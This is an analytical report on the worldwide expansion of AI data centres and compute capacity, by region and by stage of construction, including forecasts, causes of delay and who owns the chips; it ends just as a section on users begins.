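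The UAE is revising its plans, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The first phase is likely to stay where it is, with added protection. The rest of the 5 GW will probably go to several sites across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and air defences, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. These details come from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect costs or timing. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

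Protection would probably cost less than delay. Buildings, land and utility works account for about $12 billion of the $38 billion that a gigawatt costs, so making them 25% more expensive would raise the total by about 8%. Another disadvantage of spreading out the chips is that separate sites are less suitable for training, though they would still suit inference. Epoch AI would also normally count them as several data centres, which would change the statistics.

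The war had not stopped construction by September. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that state-backed companies in the UAE kept building after taking steps to protect their workers, and that Humain said its plans were on schedule. Humain was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 66 MW, or around 1% of its 6 GW plan. Humain could borrow more against that money.

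A long war could also reduce the Gulf's investment in other countries. In April, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the construction of AI data centres worldwide, but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The UAE has agreed to help finance Stargate's American sites, so the US could be affected too.

### Malaysia

Malaysia has made more progress than the Gulf, with less publicity. Nearly all the attention is on Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor had no data centres a few years ago, according to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*, and one of its technology parks was still a textile complex in 2020.

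The DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, is growing quickly. In April 2026 it had 240 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 282,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*. By October, Epoch AI estimated 473 MW and the equivalent of 584,000 H100s, or about 1.5% of the world's AI compute. The site uses Nvidia H100 and B300 chips, and these figures exclude three older buildings. DayOne also has a campus at Kempas, elsewhere in Johor. The directory Baxtel lists five other developers' projects within about 5 km of one Johor campus.

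Singapore's shortage of space and power has driven much of this growth. Companies there have to apply to the government for data centre capacity. Building is cheaper in Johor, which is close enough to serve Singapore's users with almost no delay. Xie and colleagues expect AI data centres' electricity use to rise 8.1-fold in Malaysia between 2024 and 2030, far faster than in Singapore.

Both American and Chinese companies use data centres in Johor. The Chinese companies include ByteDance and Tencent, according to KrASIA. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips at Nusajaya, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Johor's compute serves each country.

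Trade records show the same boom but are harder to interpret. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of AI chips and similar processors from January to April 2025, 32% more than in all of 2024, according to Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny*. At Epoch AI's average cost per megawatt for servers and networks, this would equip about 250 MW, close to the capacity Nusajaya had a year later. Some of the equipment may have gone to other Malaysian sites or left the country, in some cases smuggled to China.

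The most immediate threat to this growth is political. American restrictions on advanced chips and the November 2026 rule on renting compute to Chinese companies could leave some sites without chips or customers. Demand for AI compute is high, so developers could offer the space to other companies, though perhaps at lower rents.

Power and water are slower problems. A 500 MW site can use more electricity than the roughly 250,000 households in Johor Bahru, the state's largest city, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysia's water regulator has warned of widespread shortages within five years even without demand from data centres, and the hot climate increases the need for cooling. The grid relies heavily on fossil fuels, and Xie and colleagues expect emissions from Malaysian AI data centres to rise 6.4-fold, nearly as much as their electricity use.

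### India, Japan and South Korea

These three countries have far larger economies than Malaysia, but none has a publicly known AI site in operation that compares with Nusajaya.

#### India

India has a huge domestic market and announced plans for gigawatt-scale campuses totalling 5 GW. The best-known plans are from Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate that wants to build 3 GW at Jamnagar, and Google, which in 2025 announced a campus of about 1 GW in Visakhapatnam. Indian and American companies could therefore each own some of the country's largest sites.

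Xie and colleagues expect AI data centres in India to use 9.7 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024, a faster rise than in Malaysia. Emissions would rise 7.5-fold because India still burns a lot of coal. The main obstacle is that power lines are built slowly. If India could build them faster, its planned tax holiday and large local demand would make it one of the strongest contenders for new data centres.

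#### Japan

Japan has strong public research computing, but there is little evidence of very large AI sites there. Its ABCI 3.0 system opened to users in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). That is about 6,100 H100e, or 1% of the compute at Nusajaya. Private companies and cloud providers have more but seldom publish totals.

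Several sites of a few hundred megawatts are being planned in Japan, Malaysia and Australia, according to Europe 2031. Japan is combining its data centre plans with investment in semiconductors, according to Geopolitical Futures' *The Great Data Center Race* (2026). Long waits for a grid connection around Tokyo will probably push the largest projects to other regions. Xie and colleagues expect emissions from Japan's AI data centres to rise 3.8-fold by 2030, slightly more than the 3.4-fold rise worldwide, which suggests that Japan's AI data centres will grow at roughly the global rate.

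#### South Korea

Forecasts for South Korea are the hardest to reconcile. Developers have announced 4 GW, but Xie and colleagues expect emissions from the country's AI data centres to stay closer to their 2024 level than those of any other major host. A cleaner grid could offset modest growth but not 4 GW of new campuses. Running at 70% of capacity, those would use:

4 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.7 ≈ 25 TWh

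That is more than the 15.2 TWh that Xie and colleagues project for China in 2030. They must have left out most of the announced Korean capacity or assumed that it opens later. That could well be right, given how late the country's grid projects run. High cloud prices still give developers good reason to keep trying to build, especially outside the crowded Seoul region.

### Europe

The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Europe 2031 counts AI data centres of 10 MW or more and forecasts that the whole continent will have about 2 GW by the end of 2026. That would be around 6% of the world's 34 GW, the rough estimate given earlier. Europe 2031 itself starts from a world total of 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 and assumes growth of about 2.2 times a year, which would put Europe's share at 3% by the end of the year.

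The same forecast puts Europe at almost 21 GW in 2031, based on the optimistic assumption that companies will build most of what they have announced. Xie and colleagues expect half as much in 2030 for all countries except the US and China combined.

#### From the old hubs to the Nordic countries

Europe's data centre industry grew up around Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. New sites in these cities typically wait seven years or more for a grid connection, and Dublin is largely closed to them. These waits probably help explain the slow growth that Xie and colleagues project for the Netherlands.

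Some large data centres can still be built in countries with long grid queues. Europe 2031 expects Germany to have 9% of Europe's AI capacity in 2031, or about 1.9 GW, and lists a Dutch site of more than 500 MW. A developer joining a seven-year queue in 2026 would not be connected until 2033, so projects due by 2031 must already have a place in the queue or another source of power. One option is to reuse old industrial sites in countries such as Germany and Poland, where some sites already have gigawatt-scale connections.

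Most of Europe's AI capacity is now in the Nordic countries, which have cheap hydropower, cool weather and more room on their grids. Nscale, a British operator of AI data centres, lists nine European locations in *Infrastructure for advanced intelligence*: four in Norway, two in Iceland, two in Britain and one in Portugal. DayOne, the company behind Nusajaya, plans a 560 MW campus near Helsinki, according to Baxtel. That is equal to more than a quarter of Europe's present AI capacity.

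The Nordic countries also have some of the cleanest electricity. Generating a kilowatt-hour emits about 7 grams of greenhouse gas in Sweden and 43 grams in France, compared with 554 grams in Poland. Companies with climate targets may value this, but it probably matters less than getting a grid connection quickly.

#### France, Spain and Portugal

France could overtake the Nordic countries because its nuclear plants provide a large and steady supply of electricity. Europe 2031 expects it to have 37% of Europe's AI capacity in 2031:

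21 GW × 0.37 ≈ 7.8 GW

The forecast capacity is almost four times what all of Europe has today, and it relies on gigawatt-scale campuses that do not exist yet. If two or three of them were not built, much of that capacity would be lost.

Spain and Portugal have plenty of sun and wind. On Europe 2031's list of the largest European clusters, only France and Portugal have planned gigawatt-scale sites. Spain is not on the list, although new sites there get a grid connection sooner than in Germany or the Netherlands. Solar farms with batteries could let some Spanish developers start sooner.

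#### The United Kingdom

The UK has the fastest projected growth in Europe, though from a very low base. Xie and colleagues expect it to reach 1.4 GW in 2030, which would be the third-largest national total in the world.

The UK government's main tool is the AI Growth Zone, an area where it promises faster planning decisions and better access to power. It named Culham, in Oxfordshire, as the first in January 2025 and has since added others. Slow grid connections hold back British data centres, so the zones address the right problem. But power lines still have to be built after planning is approved, and the zones do little about the UK's high industrial electricity prices. They will probably work best where the grid already has spare capacity, such as at old power station sites.

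#### The EU's gigafactories

The EU wants to build publicly supported AI data centres as well as attract private ones. The research organisation interface describes two programmes. The first is a network of 19 "AI factories", each with up to 25,000 H100e, for researchers, start-ups and smaller companies. The second would add five "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 H100e, for developing advanced models. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the gigafactories' capital cost.

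Five gigafactories of the minimum size would total 500,000 H100e, less than Nusajaya has already. The budget suggests that they could be larger. If €20 billion is a third of the cost, the total is €60 billion, or €12 billion per site. Even if a euro bought only one dollar, Epoch AI's average cost and the compute per megawatt of Colossus 2 would give:

$12 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW ≈ 320 MW

320 MW × 1,175 H100e per MW ≈ 370,000 H100e

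Five such sites would have about 1.9 million H100e, a large addition for Europe but only somewhat more than Colossus 2 has now.

The slow progress of the EU's gigafactories is a bigger problem than their size. The European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in them in June 2025, the month Abilene received its first Nvidia chips. By December 2025, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that no construction of the gigafactories had begun by June 2026.

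A gigafactory that started in early 2027 and took as long as a typical German project would open in mid-2030. By then the chips behind the original target of 100,000 H100e will be several generations old. Public money could still help European researchers get compute they could not afford to rent, even if the sites are too small to compete with American companies.

### Latin America and Africa

Brazil is Latin America's main contender, with two announced campuses of 1.5 GW and 1 GW. It gets most of its electricity from hydropower and other renewables, and has a large population to serve. If both campuses opened, Brazil would have more AI capacity than all of Europe has in 2026. Developers will first need customers willing to commit billions of dollars, and Brazil has no cloud company comparable to the American hyperscalers.

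Africa has about half as many data centres as Germany, which has 520. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) cites an industry directory that lists about 256 data centres of all kinds across the continent. More than half are in five countries: South Africa has 64, Nigeria 28, Kenya 19, Morocco 14 and Egypt 13.

Agbeyangi and Lukose also put Africa's share of the world's data centres at under 1%. This is plausible as a share of capacity but not of buildings, since 256 African data centres would be 2.6% of Xie and colleagues' inventory. African data centres are probably much smaller than average, and specialised AI chips are scarce outside the main technology hubs.

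Unreliable electricity is the most obvious difficulty. Daily blackouts are common in much of West and Central Africa. Grids are steadier in North Africa, Kenya and South Africa, although South Africa has a history of scheduled power cuts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have cloud regions in South Africa, which let companies rent local computing without building their own data centres.

Weak demand is another reason. Only 36% of Africans used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% of people worldwide, and a gigabyte of mobile data costs about 5% of the average monthly income. AI companies can also serve African customers from abroad. Lagos is about 5,000 km from London, well under the 7,900 km that Qu and colleagues allow for a response within 100 milliseconds. Agbeyangi and Lukose report severe delays when Africans use foreign data centres, but slow local connections may cause much of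 the delay.

#### Why most countries have little or nothing

Xie and colleagues forecast that all the countries outside the ten largest markets will together have about 3.4 GW of AI capacity in 2030, less than Louisiana alone. Their emissions projections cover 80 places, some of which are American states, so well over half of the world's roughly 195 countries appear to have no AI data centre in the inventory.

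A 100 MW data centre costs about $3.8 billion and needs as much steady electricity as a small city. Its owner also has to obtain chips that most large buyers also want, and find enough tenants or users for them. Building is difficult in a country that lacks any one of these. Data centres also create few permanent jobs, so a poor country may have better uses for its electricity than running one for foreign users.

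Smaller countries can become important hosts if they are next to a rich market with too little space or power. Malaysia did so in Johor, beside Singapore, and Norway is in a similar position next to the rest of Europe. Few African countries have such a neighbour, although Morocco and Egypt are close to Europe and have good internet cables. Their main competitors would be Spain and Portugal, which have similar sunshine and better access to customers and finance.

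### How the regions compare

| | Gulf | Malaysia, India, Japan and South Korea | Europe | Brazil and Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What runs now** | Very little; 200 MW ready in Abu Dhabi and 100 MW due in Ajman | 473 MW at Nusajaya in Johor; no comparable known site in the other three | About 2 GW, mostly in the Nordic countries | Mainly ordinary data centres and cloud regions |
| **What is under construction or planned** | 5 GW in the UAE and over 6 GW in Saudi Arabia, with only the first few hundred megawatts under way | More sites in Johor; 9 GW announced in India and South Korea | Almost 21 GW by 2031, mostly not yet built | 2.5 GW announced in Brazil |
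| **Where the power comes from** | Mostly gas, with nuclear and solar in the UAE | Grids that rely heavily on fossil fuels, with nuclear in Japan and South Korea | Nordic hydropower and French nuclear; crowded grids elsewhere | Brazilian hydropower; unreliable grids in much of Africa |
| **Who owns and uses the chips** | G42 and Humain, largely for American customers | American, Chinese and local companies; many sites do not disclose it | Cloud companies, hyperscalers and public programmes | Mainly American cloud companies in South Africa |
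| **What could stop it** | War and American licences | American rules in Malaysia; slow power lines in the other three | Grid queues, expensive power and slow public programmes | Lack of finance, customers and, in Africa, reliable power |
| **Share of world AI capacity since 2024** | Small gain once the new sites are running | Up in Malaysia; unclear in the others | Probably down | No sign of a gain |

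Malaysia is the country most likely to have gained a significant share of the world's AI compute since 2024. Compute at Nusajaya doubled between April and October 2026, while the world's total probably grew by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7. The UAE should also gain share once the chips in Abu Dhabi are running, because their 253,000 H100 equivalents would be about 0.6% of the world total.

Europe's share has probably fallen. Europe 2031 puts it at roughly 5%, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Europe's capacity is growing, but more slowly than that of the US. If construction matches what Xie and colleagues expect, the UK and India could considerably increase their shares of AI electricity use by 2030, while the shares of the Netherlands and Singapore would each fall by more than half.

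## How much of what is announced gets built, and when?

Developers start building only a minority of the large data centres they announce, but they finish most of those they start, often months late. Nobody publishes completion rates for each stage of a project, so the evidence comes from commercial trackers, whose totals differ several-fold, and from individual sites that researchers have followed by satellite.

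### The capacity due in 2025 and 2026

Most news reports on delays rely on Sightline Climate, which in February 2026 was tracking 777 data centres above 50 MW announced since 2024, totalling 190 GW. Wang's *Data center outlook* (2026) reports that 26% of the capacity due in 2025 slipped, and that another 10% of projects moved their opening dates without much notice. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 GW opened in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies puts the figure at 8.9 GW, according to BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*.

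Developers had promised at least 16 GW of data centre capacity for 2026, in about 140 projects. In February, 5 GW of this was under construction and about 11 GW showed no sign of work. Sightline predicted that 30–50% of the 16 GW would be late, which leaves 8–11 GW on time. That forecast was generous, because 3–6 GW that had not been started would have had to be built within ten months, and Sightline estimates that a typical build takes 12–18 months.

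News outlets then reported "delayed" projects as "delayed or cancelled", although Sightline had found only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media (2026). Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom hits supply and power limits in the US* (2026) gives the capacity with no clear progress as 16 GW, but that was the total for the whole year.

Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, shows that Sightline, which changed its name to Currence in June, was still giving the February figures in July. Those figures don't cover anything that opened after February. Other forecasts for the year differ widely. SynMax, an energy data company, expects about 200 projects and 10 GW, down from the nearly 600 projects and more than 30 GW that developers first announced. In June, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expected 21 GW in the United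 States alone.

Chips provide a rough check on how 2026 turned out. If the world's working AI compute rose from 16 million to about 40 million H100e during the year, and the new chips deliver as much per megawatt as those at Colossus 2, they need:

24,000,000 ÷ 1,175 H100e per MW ≈ 20 GW of IT power

That is more than the total capacity on Sightline's list for 2026. Some of the chips will have gone into smaller sites or existing halls. The 40 million figure could also be a third too high, which would cut the result to about 9 GW, within Sightline's forecast. On balance, developers probably built more in 2026 than Sightline expected.

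At least one older forecast now looks too low. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecast that American AI data centres would need 20–30 GW by late 2027. If the US has 70% of the world's roughly 34 GW, it already has about 24 GW, which is within that range a year early.

### Sightline's 5 GW and SemiAnalysis's 60 GW

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) put the capacity under construction at 60 GW and forecast that 50 GW would open in 2027. The construction figure is twelve times Sightline's. Much of the gap arises because the two firms count different things.

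| | Sightline, February 2026 | SemiAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 5 GW | 60 GW |
| Opening date | 2026 only | Not limited to one year |
| Sites | Over 50 MW, announced since 2024 | Several hundred, including sites that companies build for their own use |
| Main evidence | A database of announced projects | Satellite images, local filings and leases |

Comparing only sites due in 2027 removes the largest of these differences. In spring 2026, 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was under construction, according to Sightline figures in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). By October, SemiAnalysis had found more than 24 GW at just 40 campuses, most more than half finished. For both figures to be right, developers would have had to start about 18 GW after the spring count and get most of it half built by October. Only a few very fast builders could do that, so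 Sightline probably missed many sites.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, make the same criticism. They calculate that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. In their view, Sightline's list consists mainly of large public announcements, which are the projects most likely to slip.

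"Under construction" is a loose term, however. JLL counted 66 GW in North America in mid-2026, while Data Centre Magazine (2026) gives 25.3 GW for the Americas in June, with customers already committed to 88.9% of it. One surveyor might count an entire campus once work begins on the first hall, while another counts only that hall. Outsiders cannot check which method SemiAnalysis uses.

It has also pushed back part of its forecast since October. In November it delayed the expected dates for 5.8 GW of American capacity that had been due between mid-2027 and mid-2028, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). Even if all of that had been due in 2027, about 44 GW would remain in that year's forecast.

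The investor Brad Gerstner guesses that only about 25 GW will open in 2027. Chip sales suggest more. The compute of new chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency about 1.4-fold, so the power they need grows about 1.8-fold:

20 GW × 1.8 = 36 GW of IT power

36 GW × 1.2 to 1.4 ≈ 43–50 GW of facility power

By the same calculation, the 2026 chips needed 24–28 GW of facility power, so Gerstner's guess implies almost no growth. The calculation depends on the accuracy of the 2026 estimate, and growth could slow.

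Satellite images should settle most of the disagreement by the end of 2027. If the 40 campuses open on time, they will supply nearly all of Gerstner's 25 GW, not counting the hundreds of other sites. If many are still waiting for power, SemiAnalysis has mistaken installed equipment for capacity that is about to open.

### How long a large campus takes

Large campuses take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to Epoch AI figures reported by GlobeSt (2026). Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete. It then estimates when the campus passes 1 GW of facility power. Some of these dates are in the future, so the range includes both measured and planned times.

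The pace of construction varies widely among sites that are already running. From the start of land clearing, Colossus 2 gained an average of about 60 MW of IT power a month, Abilene 28 MW and Huawei's Horinger site 5 MW. The measured build time also depends on the starting point. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data centre, so a new company that promises to open within a year of its first announcement deserves little trust.

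The largest single site has grown quickly nonetheless.

| Date | Largest site by IT power | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| November 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| December 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW |

The early figures come from Epoch AI. The first and last rows alone give a doubling time of nearly twelve months, longer than the ten months in Epoch AI's trend. The record for compute was 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and about 1.1 million two years later.

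### Why projects slip or vanish

#### Electrical equipment

A large site needs transformers to lower the voltage of the incoming power, and switchgear to control the current and cut it off. Before 2020, high-power transformers took 24–30 months to arrive, and they can now take five years, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Switchgear takes 45–80 weeks to arrive, according to Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Electrical equipment may be less than 10% of a data centre's cost, but one missing part can keep the whole site from opening.

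Companies can still build in 18 months because they order these parts long before they start. Hyperscalers order them while planning the site. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power equipment commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue, which pushes companies with less money to the back. Several large manufacturers have sold their main products three to four years ahead. Hitachi Energy announced a new American factory in September 2025 but does not expect to open it until 2028.

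Many developers have meanwhile turned to China for transformers. The US imported fewer than 1,500 Chinese high-power transformers in 2022 and more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. Buying from China shortens the wait but exposes projects to tariffs and trade disputes.

#### Labour and inexperience

Introl, which sells data centre services, puts the shortage of American construction workers at 439,000. Prefabricated parts reduce the work on site but do not eliminate it. DataOne, a developer with no previous American data centres, planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The shell went up quickly, but some suppliers were late, and fitting the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first phase took 10–11 months, which is still fast for the industry. At the end of 2025, about 25 MW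 of the promised 100 MW was running.

Wang told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies. Delays also affect experienced companies such as QTS, a large developer. About a quarter of the nearly 5 GW it had announced since January 2024 was still under construction in February 2026, despite commitments to open by the end of 2025.

#### Permits and gas pipelines

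Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it expected to deliver a large campus in New Mexico in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the campus to get its first power in 2029. The developer had applied to build two gas plants, each emitting just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply, but state officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026 the state also refused to let the site's gas pipeline cross state land. In April Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the pipeline's route.

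Local opposition slowed each step and is spreading. Fortune (2026) reports as much opposition in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

#### Finance and customers

Oracle and OpenAI discussed expanding Abilene from 1.2 to 2 GW, but dropped the idea after disputes over financing and repeated changes to OpenAI's demand forecasts, according to the newsletter Powerstack. Meta quickly showed interest in the space. A cancellation by one tenant may therefore not reduce the capacity that gets built. Cutbacks can also be temporary. Microsoft sharply reduced its leasing in late 2024, then signed binding contracts for 10 GW in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

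Even the richest companies now have to borrow. Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. Investors were still willing to lend in the first half of the year, when, by Steele's count, companies issued $250 billion of AI-related bonds. In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading AI developers.

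The outlook worsened in the autumn. SemiAnalysis now sees less debt and equity available, especially for projects not backed by a hyperscaler. It cut its forecast of the power demand from Nvidia's chips by 14% for 2027 and 35% for 2028. Projects that depend on small cloud companies are probably the least likely to be built.

#### Chips

A chip shortage would instead leave finished buildings without chips to run. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processors could replace buildings and power as the main constraint in 2027–28. Trackers would still record the buildings as complete, so completion rates would rise while computing capacity lagged behind them. New chips can also delay construction. Core Scientific, a developer in Texas, cited redesigns for Nvidia's GB200 among the reasons its Denton site fell behind schedule.

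#### One project, several grid requests

Suppose a company wants to build one 500 MW campus and asks five utilities for a connection of that size. Together, the utilities record 2,500 MW of demand. When the company picks one site and withdraws the other four requests, 80% of the recorded demand disappears, even though the company is still building all it planned to.

Duplicates and purely speculative requests together can swamp the real ones. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 410 GW, over 87% of it from data centres. SemiAnalysis classifies 311 GW as "phantom" data centre demand:

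410 GW × 0.87 − 311 GW ≈ 46 GW

Only about 13% of the data centre requests would then be real. Requests from large users nationwide rose from a little over 500 GW in December 2025 to more than 1,000 GW by June. Requiring fees and proof of control over a site deters some of these requests. Speculative filings in Texas slowed after a new law required both.

### The ranking that counted plans as compute

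A ranking of countries by AI compute that circulated widely in 2025 listed the United States at 39.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) and the UAE at 23 million. According to Epoch AI, chip designers had delivered about 15 million H100e worldwide by late 2025. The ranking's combined figure for the two countries was therefore more than four times the world total.

The ranking almost certainly counted planned sites as existing ones. Stargate UAE still had no working chips in late November 2026. Even the full 5 GW plan for the Abu Dhabi campus cannot explain the figure:

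23,000,000 H100e ÷ 5,000 MW = 4,600 H100e per MW

That is about four times the compute per megawatt of Colossus 2. The ranking must also be based on much better chips, include other projects or contain a conversion error. The American figure is about equal to the estimate for the entire world a year later, at the end of 2026.

Counting announced capacity as built favours countries that publicise their plans. The Gulf states announce gigawatt campuses years ahead, whereas China discloses little about the sites it already runs. Anyone using a national total can quickly check whether all the countries' totals add up to more chips than have been sold, and whether the largest sites on the list have opened.

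### Discounting a pipeline by stage

A reasonable forecast counts a smaller share of a project's planned capacity if the project is at an earlier stage. The shares below are rough estimates of how much of that capacity will be running on the date the developer gives.

| Stage | Share to count | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and electrical equipment installed | 90% | 80–100% |
| Under construction | 75% | 60–85% |
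| At least two of land, power and permits secured | 50% | 30–70% |
| Announced only | 15% | 5–30% |

The 75% comes from Sightline's finding that 26% of the capacity due in 2025 slipped. Some of that capacity may never have been under construction, so the true share could be higher. The 90% for sites with their equipment installed allows for late problems like those in New Jersey. SemiAnalysis's forecasts for the end of 2026 changed by only 1–5% in six months, which supports a high figure.

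The 15% is close to the share of Texas requests that SemiAnalysis considers real. It should be well below a third, because SynMax expects about a third of everything once due in 2026 to arrive, and that includes projects that were already under way. CleanTechnica reports that Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, similarly found 33% of 241 GW of disclosed capacity under active development. The 50% is a judgement, set between the figures for the stages on either side. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has two, and preferably all three, of land, power and permits.

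A project that is due within a year but shows no construction should count as zero for that date, since even fast builds usually take longer. The sum should also exclude grid requests, because most real projects will already appear under another stage.

Jefferies found that 12 of the 24 GW due in the US in 2026 was under construction, according to The Register. Testing the rule on that figure gives 12 × 0.75 = 9 GW, close to SynMax's 10 GW but less than half of the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expected. If SemiAnalysis is right, the estimate is too low mainly because the tracker's list omits sites, which changing the discount can't fix.

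#### The UAE's 5 GW campus

The first two buildings of the UAE's campus are complete. The other 800 MW of the first phase has land and a developer with government backing, so 50% seems fair. The remaining 4 GW has no firm opening date, and the UAE is redesigning it after the Iranian attacks, so the calculation uses an assumed date of 2030.

| Part of the campus | Announced | Share counted | Expected in 2030 |
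|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 MW | 90% | 180 MW |
| Rest of the first phase | 800 MW | 50% | 400 MW |
| Later phases | 4,000 MW | 15% | 600 MW |
| Total | 5,000 MW | 24% | 1,180 MW |

The ranges in the rule give an estimate of 600 to 1,960 MW. At the compute per megawatt that Epoch AI expects for the first phase, the central estimate would amount to about 2.4 million H100e, roughly a tenth of the ranking's 2025 figure for the UAE.

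More than half of the 1,180 MW comes from later phases that could easily be built in full or not at all. The rule works better for a country with dozens of projects, where successes and failures partly cancel out. The rule also assumes that the owner can get chips, which for the UAE depends on American licences.

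## How well does construction predict a country's AI capacity?

Construction shows where AI chips will run, but it shows much less about who will own or use them and which government will have power over them. "A country's AI capacity" can refer to any of these, so the same data centre can count towards different countries depending on the definition.

### Four meanings of national AI capacity

Compute on a country's soil comes from all the AI chips inside its borders, whoever owns them. Owned compute belongs to the country's companies and public bodies, wherever the chips are. Used compute is what the country's AI developers train and run their models on, including rented chips. A government can also direct some compute by law, for example by reserving it for certain users or cutting others off.

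| Site or contract | Location | Chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | UAE | Probably G42, an Emirati company | OpenAI (planned) |
| Oracle's cluster in Johor | Malaysia | Probably Oracle | ByteDance |
| 15,000 Nvidia B200s | Japan | Probably a Japanese cloud provider | Tencent |
| Colossus 1 | United States | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to chips in Japan. The roughly 15,000 chips, at 2.5 H100e each, provide about 37,500 H100e, six times as much as Japan's public ABCI 3.0 system. A survey of data centre construction would count all of this capacity as Japan's, although a Chinese company uses it.

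The American government has some power over the compute in all four cases. The Tencent contract is about 50 times the size that requires a licence under the November 2026 rule on remote access. A host government can also make laws for a site and could cut off its electricity, but it usually can't get more Nvidia chips if Washington objects.

### Who owns, uses and controls the world's compute?

The United States leads China under every definition of AI capacity, but the size of its lead varies widely. The rows below use slightly different dates and totals, so small differences between them mean little.

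| Share of world AI compute | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| On its soil | 72% | 9–10% |
| Owned by its companies | At least 74% | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Used by its developers | About 38%, counting only five developers | Up to 14% |
| Within its government's legal reach | Roughly 82–87% | Probably about 10% |

#### Owners

The five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites add nearly 3%. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100 equivalents, which is more than all the compute Chinese companies can access at home or abroad.

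Epoch AI estimates these shares by dividing the chips each designer has sold among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own site studies. It does not identify the buyers of a significant minority of the chips. Its figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk's count of legal purchases and Chinese-made chips comes to nearly 7%, or about 6% without the smaller Chinese chip designers. The two estimates agree well, but partly because ChinaTalk takes much of its data from Epoch AI.

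American companies also run much of the capacity in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects, together worth $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the US. The researchers searched for projects country by country until the third quarter of 2024 and recorded who ran each data centre or provided cloud services there. Few projects disclosed their chips, so the study used investment as a rough substitute for compute.

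| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other domestic companies | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for nearly half of the investment, because their projects were much larger. Their true share could be higher, since they account for about 75% of the investment with a known operator. But large American cloud companies tend to publicise their spending, while small local operators may never publish a figure, which could inflate the American share. The data predate the Gulf's gigawatt campuses, where state-backed local companies will own many of the chips, so the domestic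 share has probably risen.

#### Users

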